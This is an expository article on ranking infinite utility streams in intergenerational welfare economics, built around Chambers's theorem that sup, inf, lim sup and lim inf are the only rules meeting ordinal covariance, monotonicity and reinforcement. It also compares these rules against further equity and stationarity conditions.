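# Christopher Chambers's theorem on sup, inf, lim sup and lim inf as rules for ranking infinite utility streams

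## Ranking endless sequences of generations by their extreme values

Intergenerational equity is the part of welfare economics that studies how to weigh the well-being of people alive now against that of people not yet born. Questions about climate change or the loss of species have no natural end date, so economists often model the future as an endless sequence of generations and look for a rule to rank these futures. Chambers (2009) proved a theorem about four such rules in *Intergenerational equity*. Each ranks futures by one extreme level of well-being: the highest or lowest in the sequence, or the highest or lowest that keeps coming back. The rules look crude, and they are interesting mostly because more familiar rules run into trouble when there are infinitely many generations.

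### Sums and discounted sums

In the standard model, set out in Lauwers's *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (2014), each generation lives for exactly one period. A utility stream is an infinite sequence of numbers x = (x₁, x₂, x₃, ...), in which xₜ is the average well-being of generation t. The model leaves out inequality within a generation and holds population size fixed. It assumes that levels of well-being can be compared across generations, so it is meaningful to say that generation 9 is better off than generation 5. A social welfare function f assigns one real number to every utility stream. Since any two real numbers can be compared, f ranks all streams completely, with x at least as good as y exactly when f(x) ≥ f(y).

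For a finite number of generations, a utilitarian would let f be the sum of the utilities. For an infinite number, the sum usually has no finite value. The streams (1, 1, 1, ...) and (2, 2, 2, ...) both add up to infinity, although every generation is better off in the second. The running total of (1, −1, 1, −1, ...) alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Frank Ramsey met the same problem in 1928, in one of the first formal studies of saving over an endless horizon. Many feasible plans can reach an infinite total, in which case the total gives no reason to choose one over another.

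Discounting repairs the arithmetic. Pick a number α between 0 and 1 and set

f(x) = (1 − α)(x₁ + αx₂ + α²x₃ + ...).

If the utilities stay within fixed bounds, this sum is finite. Tjalling Koopmans showed that five plausible-looking conditions together imply a rule of this form, up to a transformation of each generation's utility. But the weights shrink with every step into the future, so later generations count for less only because they come later. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, traces this objection to the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick and to Ramsey, who thought that any case for preferring one generation to another arises "merely from the weakness of the imagination".

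Discounting has a large effect even at modest rates. Lauwers's survey reproduces a table of the smallest return that would justify investing one dollar for the future instead of consuming it now. For a payoff 200 years away, that return is about $16 at a discount rate of 1.4 percent and about $206 at 2.7 percent. For a payoff 1,000 years away, the returns at the same rates are roughly $1.1 million and $372 billion.

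Lauwers also gives an example with a forest. In one plan, the first n generations cut little and get utility 0.1 each, the next n cut at full capacity and get 1 each, and after that the forest is gone and everyone gets 0. In the other plan, every generation cuts sustainably and gets 0.25. The discounted value of the first plan is 0.1 + 0.9αⁿ − α²ⁿ, which peaks at 0.3025 when αⁿ = 0.45, compared with 0.25 for the sustainable plan. With a discount factor of α = 0.9862, a planner would therefore rather have the forest gone after generation 114 (n = 57) than keep it.

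Discounting still has serious defenders. Kenneth Arrow pointed out that if an investment by the first generation yields benefits for ever, the undiscounted gain outweighs any finite loss, so the best plan demands nearly everything from that generation. Koopmans called the neglect of distant generations "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin," though he said he had an ethical preference for neutrality between generations.

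### Equal treatment and improvement

Economists express equal treatment as anonymity, which comes in two strengths. By the definitions in Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, finite anonymity requires f(x) = f(y) whenever y is a reordering of finitely many generations of x. The streams

(3, 1, 2, 2, 2, ...)  
(1, 3, 2, 2, 2, ...)

must have the same value. A discounted sum puts the upper one ahead, so it violates even this condition.

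Strong anonymity requires the same indifference for every reordering, including those that move infinitely many generations. It forces a tie between

(1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...)  
(0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...)

although no finite reordering turns one into the other. The condition is more drastic than it looks. Take a stream in which 99 generations out of every 100 have utility 1 and the remaining one has 0, and another with the proportions reversed. Both contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so a reordering can match them up, and strong anonymity makes them equally good.

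The other demand is that improvements should count. Strong Pareto requires f(x) > f(y) if at least one generation is better off in x and none is worse off. So the upper stream here must be strictly better:

(2, 1, 1, 1, ...)  
(1, 1, 1, 1, ...)

Weak Pareto requires a strict preference only if every single generation gains. It has no bearing on that pair, but it does settle this one:

(2, 2, 2, 2, ...)  
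(1, 1, 1, 1, ...)

In a finite society, the sum of utilities satisfies both anonymity and strong Pareto. Over an infinite future, the two principles are in tension, and Pivato and Fleurbaey (2024) write in *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics* that the impossibility results in this literature mostly concern that tension.

### What nobody can combine

Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, studied when preferences over an endless future must be impatient. He defined the distance between two streams as the largest gap between them in any one period. A ranking is continuous if sufficiently small changes, measured by that distance, never overturn a strict preference. Diamond's theorem, which he credited to Yaari, is that no complete and transitive ranking of streams with utilities between 0 and 1 satisfies continuity, finite anonymity and strong Pareto.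 Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel later showed that the contradiction remains even if strong Pareto is replaced by weak Pareto. Giving up continuity avoids the contradiction, and Lauwers regards that as no great loss, since whether a ranking is continuous depends on the distance chosen.

In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed that dropping continuity does not remove the conflict if the ranking must come from a social welfare function, which assigns a real number to each stream. No such function satisfies both finite anonymity and strong Pareto. A counting argument shows that this holds even if the only utility levels are 0 and 1.

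Let q₁, q₂, q₃, and so on be a list of the rational numbers between 0 and 1. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream that gives generation n utility 1 if qₙ < r and 0 otherwise, and let x⁺(r) be the same stream with one of its zeros raised to 1. By strong Pareto, f(x⁺(r)) is greater than f(x(r)), so there is a gap between the two values. If s is a larger number between r and 1, infinitely many generations have 1 in x(s) and 0 in x(r). By finite anonymity, moving the extra 1 in x⁺(r) to one of those generations doesn't change the stream's value. x(s) then has a 1 wherever the rearranged stream does, and at other generations too. So f(x(s)) is greater than f(x⁺(r)) by strong Pareto, and the gaps for r and s do not overlap. Each gap contains a rational number, so there would have to be as many rational numbers as real ones. Since there are fewer, no such f exists.

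Whether a finitely anonymous social welfare function can satisfy weak Pareto, instead of strong, depends on which utility levels are possible. Dubey and Laguzzi cite a 2011 result by Dubey and Mitra that such a function exists if and only if the set of possible levels contains no subset ordered like the integers, endless in both directions. The levels 1, 2, 3, ... contain no such subset, and the minimum of the stream is one function that works. An interval of real numbers does contain one, so every finitely anonymous social welfare function on an interval, including the four rules, violates even weak Pareto. Dubey and Laguzzi prove the same equivalence for a somewhat stronger condition, which requires a stream to be ranked strictly higher if no generation loses and all but finitely many gain.

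Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that finite anonymity and strong Pareto can both be satisfied if one also gives up numerical values and asks only for a complete and transitive ranking. The proof, in Zame's sketch, starts by placing y above x whenever some finite reordering of y is at least as good as x for every generation and better for at least one. This leaves many pairs unranked. A lemma by Edward Szpilrajn guarantees that some complete ranking extends this partial one, but the lemma depends on the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that says certain selections exist without giving a method for making them.

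Zame proved that this reliance is unavoidable. For utilities between 0 and 1, any complete ranking with finite anonymity and weak Pareto, regarded as a set of pairs of streams, is non-measurable, meaning it is too irregular to have a volume. So nobody can prove that such a ranking exists from the usual axioms of set theory if the axiom of choice is replaced by "dependent choice", a weaker axiom that suffices for nearly all of economics. Even with the full axiom of choice, nobody can define a specific ranking and prove that it is complete and has both properties. In a correction to Zame's paper, *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen found that a preliminary theorem is false but confirmed that these results stand.

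Lauwers (2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method, for streams of zeros and ones. He uses a Pareto condition between weak and strong, which says that a stream must be strictly better if infinitely many generations gain and none loses. A finitely anonymous ranking that meets this condition is either incomplete or has no explicit description. Lauwers proves this by constructing a non-Ramsey set from any complete ranking of this kind. A non-Ramsey set is a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers such that every infinite set of whole numbers has some infinite subsets in the collection and some outside it. Proving that such a set exists again requires more than dependent choice. In the working paper, Lauwers (2009) borrows the mathematician Hermann Weyl's comparison of a pure existence proof to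 news of a treasure whose location is not given, and adds that nobody will ever find the treasure in this case.

A planner needs a rule that can actually be applied. That means giving up completeness, anonymity or Pareto, at least in part.

### The four rules

The sup, inf, lim sup and lim inf rules keep completeness and anonymity. For a bounded stream x, their definitions are as follows.

- **sup x** (the supremum) is the least upper bound of the stream: the smallest number that no generation's utility exceeds.
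- **inf x** (the infimum) is the greatest lower bound: the largest number that no generation's utility falls below.
- **lim sup x** (the limit superior) is the limit of the suprema of the tails. For each n, take the supremum of (xₙ, xₙ₊₁, ...). As n grows these numbers never rise, and lim sup x is the value they approach.
- **lim inf x** (the limit inferior) is the limit of the infima of the same tails, which never fall as n grows.

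The definitions use bounds because an infinite stream may have no maximum or minimum. The stream (0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, ...) rises towards 1, so its supremum is 1 although no generation has utility 1.

The utility stream x = (5, 0, 2, 3, 2, 3, ...) alternates between 2 and 3 from the third generation on. Its supremum is 5 and its infimum is 0. Removing generation 1 lowers the supremum to 3, and it stays at 3 however many more generations one removes, so lim sup x = 3. Removing generations 1 and 2 raises the infimum to 2, and it stays there, so lim inf x = 2.

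The upper and lower rules are mirror images. A number b is an upper bound of a set exactly when −b is a lower bound of the negated set, so the supremum of each tail of x equals minus the infimum of the same tail of −x. Letting n grow gives

lim sup(x) = −lim inf(−x),

and likewise sup(x) = −inf(−x). In the example, −x is (−5, 0, −2, −3, −2, −3, ...). Its limit inferior is −3, which gives lim sup x = 3 as before.

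Ranking streams by inf amounts to judging a future by its worst-off generation, or by the floor that utilities approach if no generation is worst off. Lauwers calls this rule Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the position of the least advantaged. The sup rule expresses the opposite outlook, on which a future is as good as the peak it reaches or approaches, whatever happens to everybody else. It is hard to find attractive as ethics, though it has its place in the mathematics as the mirror of inf. The two limit rules disregard anything that happens only finitely often. For lim inf what matters is the worst level that keeps recurring, so a famine that ends has no effect on the value of the stream, while lim sup gives the best recurring level. ("Recurring" includes levels that the stream only keeps coming arbitrarily close to.)

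In the forest example, inf, lim inf and lim sup all rank the sustainable plan higher, giving it 0.25 and exhausting the forest 0. Sup ranks exhausting the forest higher, giving it 1 and the sustainable plan 0.25.

All four rules are complete, since each gives a real number, and all four are explicit. They are also strongly anonymous. Sup and inf depend only on the set of values, which reordering does not change. Lim sup is the one number L such that, for every positive ε, infinitely many generations have utility above L − ε and only finitely many have utility above L + ε. Reordering does not change how many generations are above a given level, so L stays the same. The same holds for lim inf by the mirror identity.

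Chambers's paper appeared online in July 2008 and in the February 2009 issue of *Social Choice and Welfare*. He proved that sup, inf, lim sup and lim inf are the only social welfare functions that behave consistently when one rescales all utilities alike, when one raises some of them, and when one combines two streams into one. Anonymity is not among these conditions. It would not single out the four rules by itself, because a function that assigns the same value to every stream is trivially anonymous, as Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020) point out in *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto*.

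## Chambers's three conditions and why only four rules meet them

Chambers states the theorem for a countable set of agents. Its three conditions concern rescaling, improving and combining streams. Alcantud and García-Sanz (2009) call them ordinal covariance, monotonicity and reinforcement in *A comment on "Intergenerational equity"*. The exact definitions and the proof given here are reconstructed from the abstract of Chambers's paper, so his own may differ in detail. The reconstructed versions apply to bounded streams, whose utilities all stay between two fixed numbers.

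### Rescaling, improving and combining

Let g be a continuous, strictly increasing function that takes every real value. Ordinal covariance requires

f(g(x₁), g(x₂), g(x₃), ...) = g(f(x))

for every stream x and every such g. The same g applies to every generation, so if generation 9 was better off than generation 5, it still is. *Lambda-quantiles under the microscope* (2026) uses the same class of functions to define the condition for random variables. Continuity matters, because even the sup rule would fail without it. The stream (0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, ...) has supremum 1. A function that leaves numbers below 1 alone and adds 1 to all others doesn't change this stream, so the supremum stays at 1, but the function turns 1 into 2.

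The case for ordinal covariance is strongest if all we know about well-being is which levels are higher. Suppose the numbers 0, 1 and 2 merely label poor, decent and flourishing lives. The labels 0, 1 and 50 would carry the same information, and the ranking of futures shouldn't depend on which labels we use. Ordinal covariance guarantees this, since f(x) ≥ f(y) implies g(f(x)) ≥ g(f(y)).

Ordinal covariance also fixes the scale of f. The function g(u) = 2u − c changes every number except c. Applying it to each entry of the stream (c, c, c, ...) leaves the stream unchanged, so g must also leave the stream's value unchanged, and that value must be c. So any stream x is exactly as good as one in which every generation has utility f(x). In *Ordinal aggregation and quantiles*, Chambers (2007) describes ordinal covariance as requiring society to measure utility in the same units as its members.

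Monotonicity requires f(x) ≥ f(y) whenever xₜ ≥ yₜ for every generation t. It is weaker than either Pareto condition, since f cannot fall when a stream improves but can stay the same, even if every generation benefits.

Reinforcement concerns two streams x and y with the same value c. They can't be laid end to end, because the first never ends, so combining them means interleaving them. A stream z combines x and y if it contains each entry of x once, each entry of y once and nothing else, in any order. Formally, there are one-to-one functions α and β from generations to generations such that z has xₜ in position α(t) and yₜ in position β(t), and every position belongs to exactly one of the two. Reinforcement requires f(z) = c for every such z. For example,

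(1, 2, 2, 2, ...) and (1, 3, 3, 3, ...)

can combine into (3, 1, 2, 1, 3, 2, 3, 2, ...), and the inf rule gives all three the value 1.

The idea comes from voting theory. In 1975 H. Peyton Young used a condition of this kind to characterize scoring rules, which give candidates points based on their place on each ballot. Under his condition, a candidate who wins in two districts voting separately should also win when the districts vote together. For streams, the districts are replaced by two populations, each with infinitely many generations. If each population is exactly as well off as it would be with c for everyone, it would be odd for the two together to be better or worse off than that.

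### The proof

Suppose a stream x contains only zeros and ones. Let g(u) = 3u/2 for u up to 1/2 and g(u) = (u + 1)/2 for larger u. This function is continuous and strictly increasing, and its only fixed points are 0 and 1. Applying g to every term leaves x unchanged, so ordinal covariance requires f(x) = g(f(x)). Therefore f(x) must be 0 or 1, not a compromise between them.

A set of generations is decisive if the stream that gives 1 to its members and 0 to everybody else has value 1. A straight-line g can turn 0 and 1 into any levels a < b, so a stream that gives b to the members of a set and a to everybody else has value b if the set is decisive and a if it isn't. The set of all generations is decisive and the empty set is not. By monotonicity, a decisive set stays decisive when it gains members.

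The decisive sets determine the value of every stream, including those with infinitely many levels. For a number t, let Sₜ be the set of generations with utility at least t. Then

f(x) = sup{t : Sₜ is decisive}.

To see this, choose m below and M above all the utilities in x, and let t lie between m and M. If Sₜ is decisive, compare x with the stream that gives t to the members of Sₜ and m to the rest. That stream has value t, and no generation is better off in it than in x, so f(x) ≥ t. If Sₜ is not decisive, compare x with the stream that gives M to the members of Sₜ and t to the rest. That stream also has value t, and no generation is worse off in it than in x, so f(x) ≤ t. As t rises, Sₜ loses members, so it is decisive below some level and not above it, and by the two inequalities that level is f(x).

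Cardin and Couceiro (2009), in *Invariant functionals on completely distributive lattices*, proved a similar result for any set of agents, finite or infinite, with a slightly different class of rescalings. Their formula, which agrees with Chambers's, takes the infimum of the utilities in each decisive set and then the supremum of these infima. For finitely many agents, *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (2009) lists the monotone rules that respect rescaling, which are exactly those built from minima and maxima, such as min(max(x₁, x₂), x₃).

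The remaining step is to find which families of decisive sets reinforcement allows. When two streams of zeros and ones combine, their numbers of ones add up, and so do their numbers of zeros. Since the order is free, every arrangement with those totals is possible.

A set of generations is split if infinitely many generations belong to it and infinitely many do not, as with the set of even-numbered generations. Combining the stream of one split set with itself can produce the stream of any other split set, so either all split sets are decisive or none are.

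Suppose every split set is decisive. Every infinite set contains a split set, so every infinite set is decisive too. If some single generation is not decisive, combining its stream with itself shows that no pair of generations is decisive. Repeating this shows the same for sets of four, eight, sixteen and so on. Every finite set is contained in one of these, so no finite set is decisive, and f is lim sup. If instead every single generation is decisive, then so is every non-empty set, and f is sup.

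Suppose that no split set is decisive. Every set that omits infinitely many generations fits inside a split set, so no such set is decisive. If some set that omits exactly one generation is decisive, combining its stream with itself shows that every set omitting two is decisive, then every set omitting four, and so on. Any set that omits only finitely many generations contains one of these decisive sets, so it is decisive too, and f is lim inf. If no set that omits exactly one generation is decisive, then no smaller set is decisive, because each fits inside a set that omits exactly one. Only the set of all generations is then decisive, so f is inf.

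| Decisive sets | f(x) is the supremum of the levels reached by | Rule | Value of (5, 0, 2, 3, 2, 3, ...) |
|---|---|---|---|
| all non-empty sets | at least one generation | sup | 5 |
| all infinite sets | infinitely many generations | lim sup | 3 |
| all sets that omit only finitely many generations | all but finitely many generations | lim inf | 2 |
| only the set of all generations | every generation | inf | 0 |

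Conversely, all four rules meet the three conditions. Applying a continuous increasing function g to every utility in a stream changes the stream's sup, inf, lim sup and lim inf by the same function, so the rules are ordinally covariant. Raising utilities never lowers any of the four values. The sup and lim sup of a combined stream are the larger of the two original values, and its inf and lim inf are the smaller, so if the original values are equal, the combined stream has the same value.

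Every rescaling in the proof is either a straight line or the function g, which bends downward once. So the theorem needs covariance only for increasing functions that are concave (never get steeper). *Quantiles and Medians* (2005), an earlier working paper on ordinally covariant rules, reports that this is also true of its own theorems.

### Where anonymity comes from

Reinforcement alone implies strong anonymity. Let y be any reordering of x, and let z be a stream formed by combining x with itself. Since y has the same entries as x, z is also a combination of y with itself. Reinforcement then gives f(z) = f(x) and f(z) = f(y), so f(x) = f(y).

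This argument works only because the entries of the two streams can be interleaved in any order. If a combination had to preserve the order within each stream, the rule f(x) = x₁, which depends only on the first generation, would meet all three conditions. It is monotone and ordinally covariant, and since the first entry of a combined stream is either x₁ or y₁, the combined stream has value c whenever both original streams do. Chambers's theorem leaves only four rules, and this is not one of them, so his condition can't be limited to combinations that preserve order. Allowing any order also fits his phrase "a countable set of agents", since the members of a set need not come in any particular order.

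The free order explains why no rule between lim sup and lim inf meets all three conditions. A finite society could use the median, here the highest level that at least half of its members reach. The median is monotone and ordinally covariant, and it also satisfies reinforcement. If at least half of each of two groups reach c, and fewer than half of each reach any higher level, the same holds for the two groups together. According to *Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009), the anonymous rules built from minima and maxima are exactly the order statistics (lowest value, second lowest, and so on), which include the median. Similar rules are available when shares of a population are well defined. In *An axiomatization of quantiles on the domain of distribution functions*, Chambers (2009) shows that ordinal covariance, a form of monotonicity and a continuity condition then lead to the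 quantiles, which pick out the level at a given share of the distribution.

For infinite streams with free reordering, shares have no such role, since all split sets are treated alike.

### Dropping one condition at a time

None of the three conditions follows from the other two. The midpoint rule, (sup x + inf x)/2, fails only ordinal covariance. It gives the stream (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) the value 1/2. Cubing every utility leaves this stream unchanged, so its value stays 1/2, but ordinal covariance requires the value to be cubed too, which would make it 1/8. The rule is monotone, and it also meets reinforcement. If two streams both have midpoint c, each has its sup as far above c as its inf is below. Their combination has the same sup and inf as the wider of the two, so its midpoint is also c.

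One rule fails only monotonicity. It gives a stream its sup if at most one utility level in the stream lies above its lim sup, and its lim sup otherwise. Then (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) has value 1, but (2, 1, 0, 0, ...) has value 0, although two generations have gained and none has lost. The rule is ordinally covariant because rescaling doesn't change how many levels lie above the lim sup. It also satisfies reinforcement. A stream has value c exactly when either its lim sup is c and the number of levels above c is not one, or its lim sup is below c and c is the only level above the lim sup. Combining any two such streams gives another stream of one of these kinds.

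The example depends on requiring g to be strictly increasing. If g could merge 1 and 2 into 1, the stream (2, 1, 0, 0, ...) would become (1, 1, 0, 0, ...) and its value under the rule would change from 0 to 1, which breaks invariance. Cardin and Couceiro allow rescalings that are flat in places, and they prove that monotonicity then follows from invariance if the utility levels form a complete chain, such as the interval from 0 to 1.

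Without reinforcement, many more rules are possible. Under the "second-lowest value" rule, a set is decisive if it omits at most one generation. This rule is strongly anonymous, monotone and ordinally covariant. It gives the stream (0, 1, 1, 1, ...) the value 1, since only one generation is below 1. Combining this stream with itself gives (0, 0, 1, 1, ...), up to reordering, which has value 0, so the rule violates reinforcement. Strong anonymity therefore can't replace reinforcement in the theorem.

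Finite anonymity would allow rules that nobody can apply. A free ultrafilter is a family of sets of generations. It contains every set that omits only finitely many generations, the overlap of any two of its members, and exactly one of each set and its complement. The rule that uses its members as the decisive sets is monotone, ordinally covariant and finitely anonymous. But Lauwers points out that although the axiom of choice implies that free ultrafilters exist, nobody can construct one. Reinforcement excludes these rules because they give one of the streams (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) the value 1 and the other the value 0.

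Chambers (2007) studied the whole class of rules that meet ordinal covariance and a mild Pareto condition, there called monotonicity, and gave several ways of writing them. One is as a Choquet expectation, a kind of average that uses weights for sets of agents, where the weights need not add up when sets are joined. If v(S) is 1 for decisive sets and 0 for all others, then for streams without negative utilities

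f(x) = ∫₀^∞ v(Sₜ) dt.

The integrand is 1 up to the level f(x) and 0 beyond it, so the area is f(x). The abstract also lists a minimax and a quantile representation. In *Quantiles and Medians*, the general rules are quantiles with respect to a "capacity", a possibly non-additive measure of the size of sets. The paper derives generalized medians by requiring the social value to reverse sign when every utility does. None of the four rules meets this requirement. To meet it, exactly one of each set and its complement would have to be decisive, but reinforcement makes the even-numbered and odd-numbered generations either both decisive or both non-decisive.

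### How much the conditions assume

Ordinal covariance is reasonable if all we can know about well-being is which levels are higher. If we can also compare the sizes of gains, a rule that meets the condition cannot use that information. For example, an ordinally covariant rule must give the stream (0, 100, 0, 100, ...) the value 0 or 100. If the value is 0, the rule ranks the stream below one in which everyone has 0.001. If it is 100, the rule ranks the stream above one in which everyone has 99.999. Information about how much people gain or lose cannot change either ranking, which is reason enough for a utilitarian to reject the condition.

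Lauwers's standard model assumes that well-being is *at least* ordinally measurable, which allows for comparing gains and losses. One could then require covariance only for straight-line rescalings, which preserve the relative sizes of differences. The theorem would no longer hold, because the midpoint of sup and inf meets this weaker condition, as does any other fixed weighted average of the two. These averages are also monotone and satisfy reinforcement, so infinitely many rules would meet the three conditions.

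Reinforcement seems reasonable in its original setting, where two districts can hold one election. But generations are ordered in time, and interleaving two streams changes the dates at which their members live. Someone who thinks timing matters, for instance because people care about the path from one generation to the next, has no reason to accept invariance under every interleaving. The condition is easier to defend for two populations considered outside time, but that already assumes dates are irrelevant.

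Reinforcement also rules out a moral judgment that a planner could reasonably make. The planner might tolerate the sacrifice of one generation but not two, as the second-lowest rule does. Combining two populations that each contain one sacrificed generation gives a population with two, which the planner would then judge worse than either alone. Under reinforcement, a rule can distinguish no sacrificed generations from some, or finitely many from infinitely many, but not one from two.

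## Further conditions that tell the four rules apart

A planner who accepts Chambers's three conditions must choose among four rules that rank streams very differently. In their comment on the theorem, Alcantud and García-Sanz show that for each rule there is an axiom that, added to the three conditions, characterizes that rule alone. They do not name the four axioms in their abstract, but suitable conditions are easy to find because the four rules rank five simple streams differently.

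| Stream | sup | lim sup | lim inf | inf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, ...) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, ...) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1, 1, 1, ...) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, ...) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each step down the table makes some generations better off and none worse off. Ordinal covariance allows only the values 0 and 1 for these streams, so each rule rises from 0 to 1 at a single step and is indifferent to the other three improvements. This step is different for each rule, so requiring a strict preference there is enough to single out the rule. For example, only lim inf ranks a future with one deprived generation above one in which every second generation is deprived.

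### One generation's loss or gain

The last step in the table corresponds to a condition called restricted dominance. It requires (a, b, b, ...) to rank below (b, b, b, ...) whenever a is less than b, so that a loss to one generation makes an otherwise equal future worse. The inf rule gives the first stream the value a and the second the value b. The other three rules give both streams the value b, so only inf satisfies the condition.

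The first step corresponds to the mirror-image condition, which ranks (b, a, a, ...) above (a, a, a, ...) and which only sup satisfies. It seems natural to want both conditions, since a famine in one generation makes a future worse and a golden age makes it better. A discounted sum satisfies both, but none of the four rules does.

A loss to one generation lowers even inf only if that generation ends up below everybody else. Alcantud and García-Sanz note in *Evaluations of Infinite Utility Streams* that inf violates weak dominance, which requires a strict improvement whenever exactly one generation gains and the rest stay as they are. For instance, changing (0, 1, 1, 1, ...) to (0, 2, 1, 1, ...) leaves inf at 0, because the first generation still has 0.

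### Narrowing gaps

Hammond equity is a condition about conflicts between two generations. Suppose one is better off than the other, the better-off one loses and the worse-off one gains, and their order stays the same. If nobody else is affected, the new stream must be at least as good as the old one. The size of the loss makes no difference. Going from

(100, 0, 0, 0, ...) to (2, 1, 0, 0, ...)

costs one generation 98 and gives another 1, and Hammond equity still doesn't allow the second stream to be worse.

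The sup rule violates the condition here, since the value falls from 100 to 2. The inf rule always satisfies it, because the worse-off generation gains and the better-off one stays above it, so the lowest level cannot fall. Lim sup and lim inf satisfy it too, but only because changing the utilities of two generations never affects their values, even when the change widens the gap.

Geir Asheim and Bertil Tungodden introduced a related condition, Hammond equity for the future, for streams that are constant from the second generation on. If the first generation makes a sacrifice that benefits all later ones, and it remains better off than they are, the resulting stream must be ranked at least as high as the original. For example, going from (4, 1, 1, ...) to (3, 2, 2, ...) raises inf, lim inf and lim sup from 1 to 2 but lowers sup from 4 to 3. So this condition also excludes only sup, but lim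 inf and lim sup now satisfy it by ranking the stream with the sacrifice strictly higher.

To separate the two limit rules by their attitude to inequality, one can extend Hammond equity to infinitely many separate pairs of generations. Narrowing the gap in every pair turns

(3, 0, 3, 0, ...) into (2, 1, 2, 1, ...).

Lim inf rises from 0 to 1, but lim sup falls from 3 to 2. Whenever x becomes y in this way, both members of each pair end up above the worse-off member's starting level. So neither inf nor lim inf can fall, and they are the only two of the four rules that satisfy the extended condition.

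Hammond equity also limits how closely any social welfare function can track single generations. Alcantud and García-Sanz prove that, for utilities between 0 and 1, no social welfare function satisfies both Hammond equity and weak dominance, even if weak dominance applies only to streams that are eventually constant. For a number r between 0 and 1/4, compare

(2r, r, 0, 0, ...) with ((1 + r)/2, r, 0, 0, ...).

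The first generation is better off in the second stream, so weak dominance puts a gap between the two values. Now take a larger number s, still below 1/4. The stream (2s, s, 0, 0, ...) gives the first generation less and the second more than ((1 + r)/2, r, 0, 0, ...), so the difference between them is smaller. By Hammond equity, its value is at least as high, so the gaps for r and s do not overlap. As in Basu and Mitra's theorem, there would have to be as many rational numbers as real ones. The argument doesn't use anonymity, so the obstacle remains for planners who care about inequality but don't insist on equal treatment.

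### Stationarity

Koopmans's conditions for discounting include stationarity, which means that if two streams give the first generation the same utility, removing that generation doesn't change their ranking. Lauwers reads this as requiring that the passage of time not affect preferences, so that if two plans treat the first t generations alike, a planner today should rank them as a planner t generations later would.

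Lim sup and lim inf satisfy stationarity, because removing one generation changes neither value. Inf does not. It is indifferent between

(0, 1, 1, 1, ...) and (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, ...),

but without the first generation the values are 1 and 0.5. Similarly, sup is indifferent between (1, 0.5, 0.5, ...) and (1, 0, 0, ...) until the first generation is gone. The failure is fairly mild, since under either rule a shared first generation can turn a strict preference into a tie but can never reverse it. A later planner may want to revise a plan that the first planner chose, but the first planner would not have minded the revision.

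The limit rules satisfy stationarity but ignore the first generation altogether, and any ordinally covariant rule that satisfies stationarity must do the same. Such a rule gives (1, 0, 0, ...) the value 0 or 1. If the value were 1, the stream would tie with (1, 1, 1, ...), and by stationarity (0, 0, 0, ...) would also tie with (1, 1, 1, ...). But the value of a constant stream is its constant level, so these two streams cannot tie, and (1, 0, 0, ...) must have value 0. By the same reasoning, (0, 1, 1, ...) has value 1. Rescaling then shows that (c, b, b, ...) has value b for any levels c and b.

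Now let x be any stream, with value b. It ties with (b, b, b, ...), and by stationarity the two still tie if both get a new first generation with utility c. So x with c in front has the same value as (c, b, b, ...), which is b whatever c is. Repeating the step shows that no finite number of early generations can affect the value.

Stationarity conflicts with equal treatment under weaker assumptions too. Lauwers gives an example that works with any two utility levels, such as 2 and 5:

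u = (5, 2, 5, 2, 5, 2, ...)  
v = (2, 5, 5, 2, 5, 2, ...)  
w = (2, 5, 2, 5, 2, 5, ...)

Swapping the first two generations turns u into v, and swapping every odd-numbered generation with the next turns u into w. Suppose a ranking is indifferent to both changes. Then v and w tie, and by stationarity they still tie after their shared first generation is removed. Removing it turns w into u, which ties with w, and turns v into (5, 5, 2, 5, 2, 5, ...), so this last stream also ties with w. Strong Pareto rules out that tie because the stream is better than w for the first generation and worse for none. The limit rules avoid the contradiction because the first generation's gain does not affect their rankings.

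Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra (2020), in *How stationarity contradicts intergenerational equity*, trace such conflicts to a general pattern. If a stationary ranking is sensitive to the interests of the present, it is less sensitive to the rest of the stream. A discounted sum fits this pattern because its weights shrink over time. The pattern does not apply to lim sup and lim inf, which are not sensitive to the present.

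### Dictatorship of the future

Graciela Chichilnisky named this kind of neglect "dictatorship of the future" in the 1990s. Suppose a rule ranks x strictly above y, and we replace the first T generations of each stream with those of any other stream, possibly a different one for each. The rule is a dictatorship of the future if x always stays strictly above y once T is large enough, so that the beginnings of the two streams do not affect any strict preference.

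Lim sup and lim inf are dictatorships of the future, because changing finitely many utilities in a stream never changes the value either rule assigns to it. Suppose the first thousand generations live at 0 in one plan and at 100 in another, and all later generations have 50 in both. Both rules assign 50 to each plan. If the later generations have 50.01 in the first plan instead, both rules rank that plan higher.

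Inf and sup are not dictatorships of the future. Inf ranks (1, 1, 1, ...) above (0, 1, 1, ...), but if the first T generations in both streams get 0 instead, the streams become identical. Sup ranks (1, 0, 0, ...) above (0, 0, 0, ...), and the same replacement makes these streams identical too. So none of the four rules both satisfies stationarity and avoids a dictatorship of the future.

| Condition | sup | lim sup | lim inf | inf |
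|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted dominance | no | no | no | yes |
| Mirror image of restricted dominance | yes | no | no | no |
| Hammond equity | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Hammond equity for infinitely many pairs | no | no | yes | yes |
| Stationarity | no | yes | yes | no |
| No dictatorship of the future | yes | no | no | yes |

Stationarity and the extended form of Hammond equity together distinguish all four rules. Lim inf satisfies both conditions, lim sup satisfies only stationarity, inf satisfies only the equity condition, and sup satisfies neither.

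### Characterizations that start from anonymity

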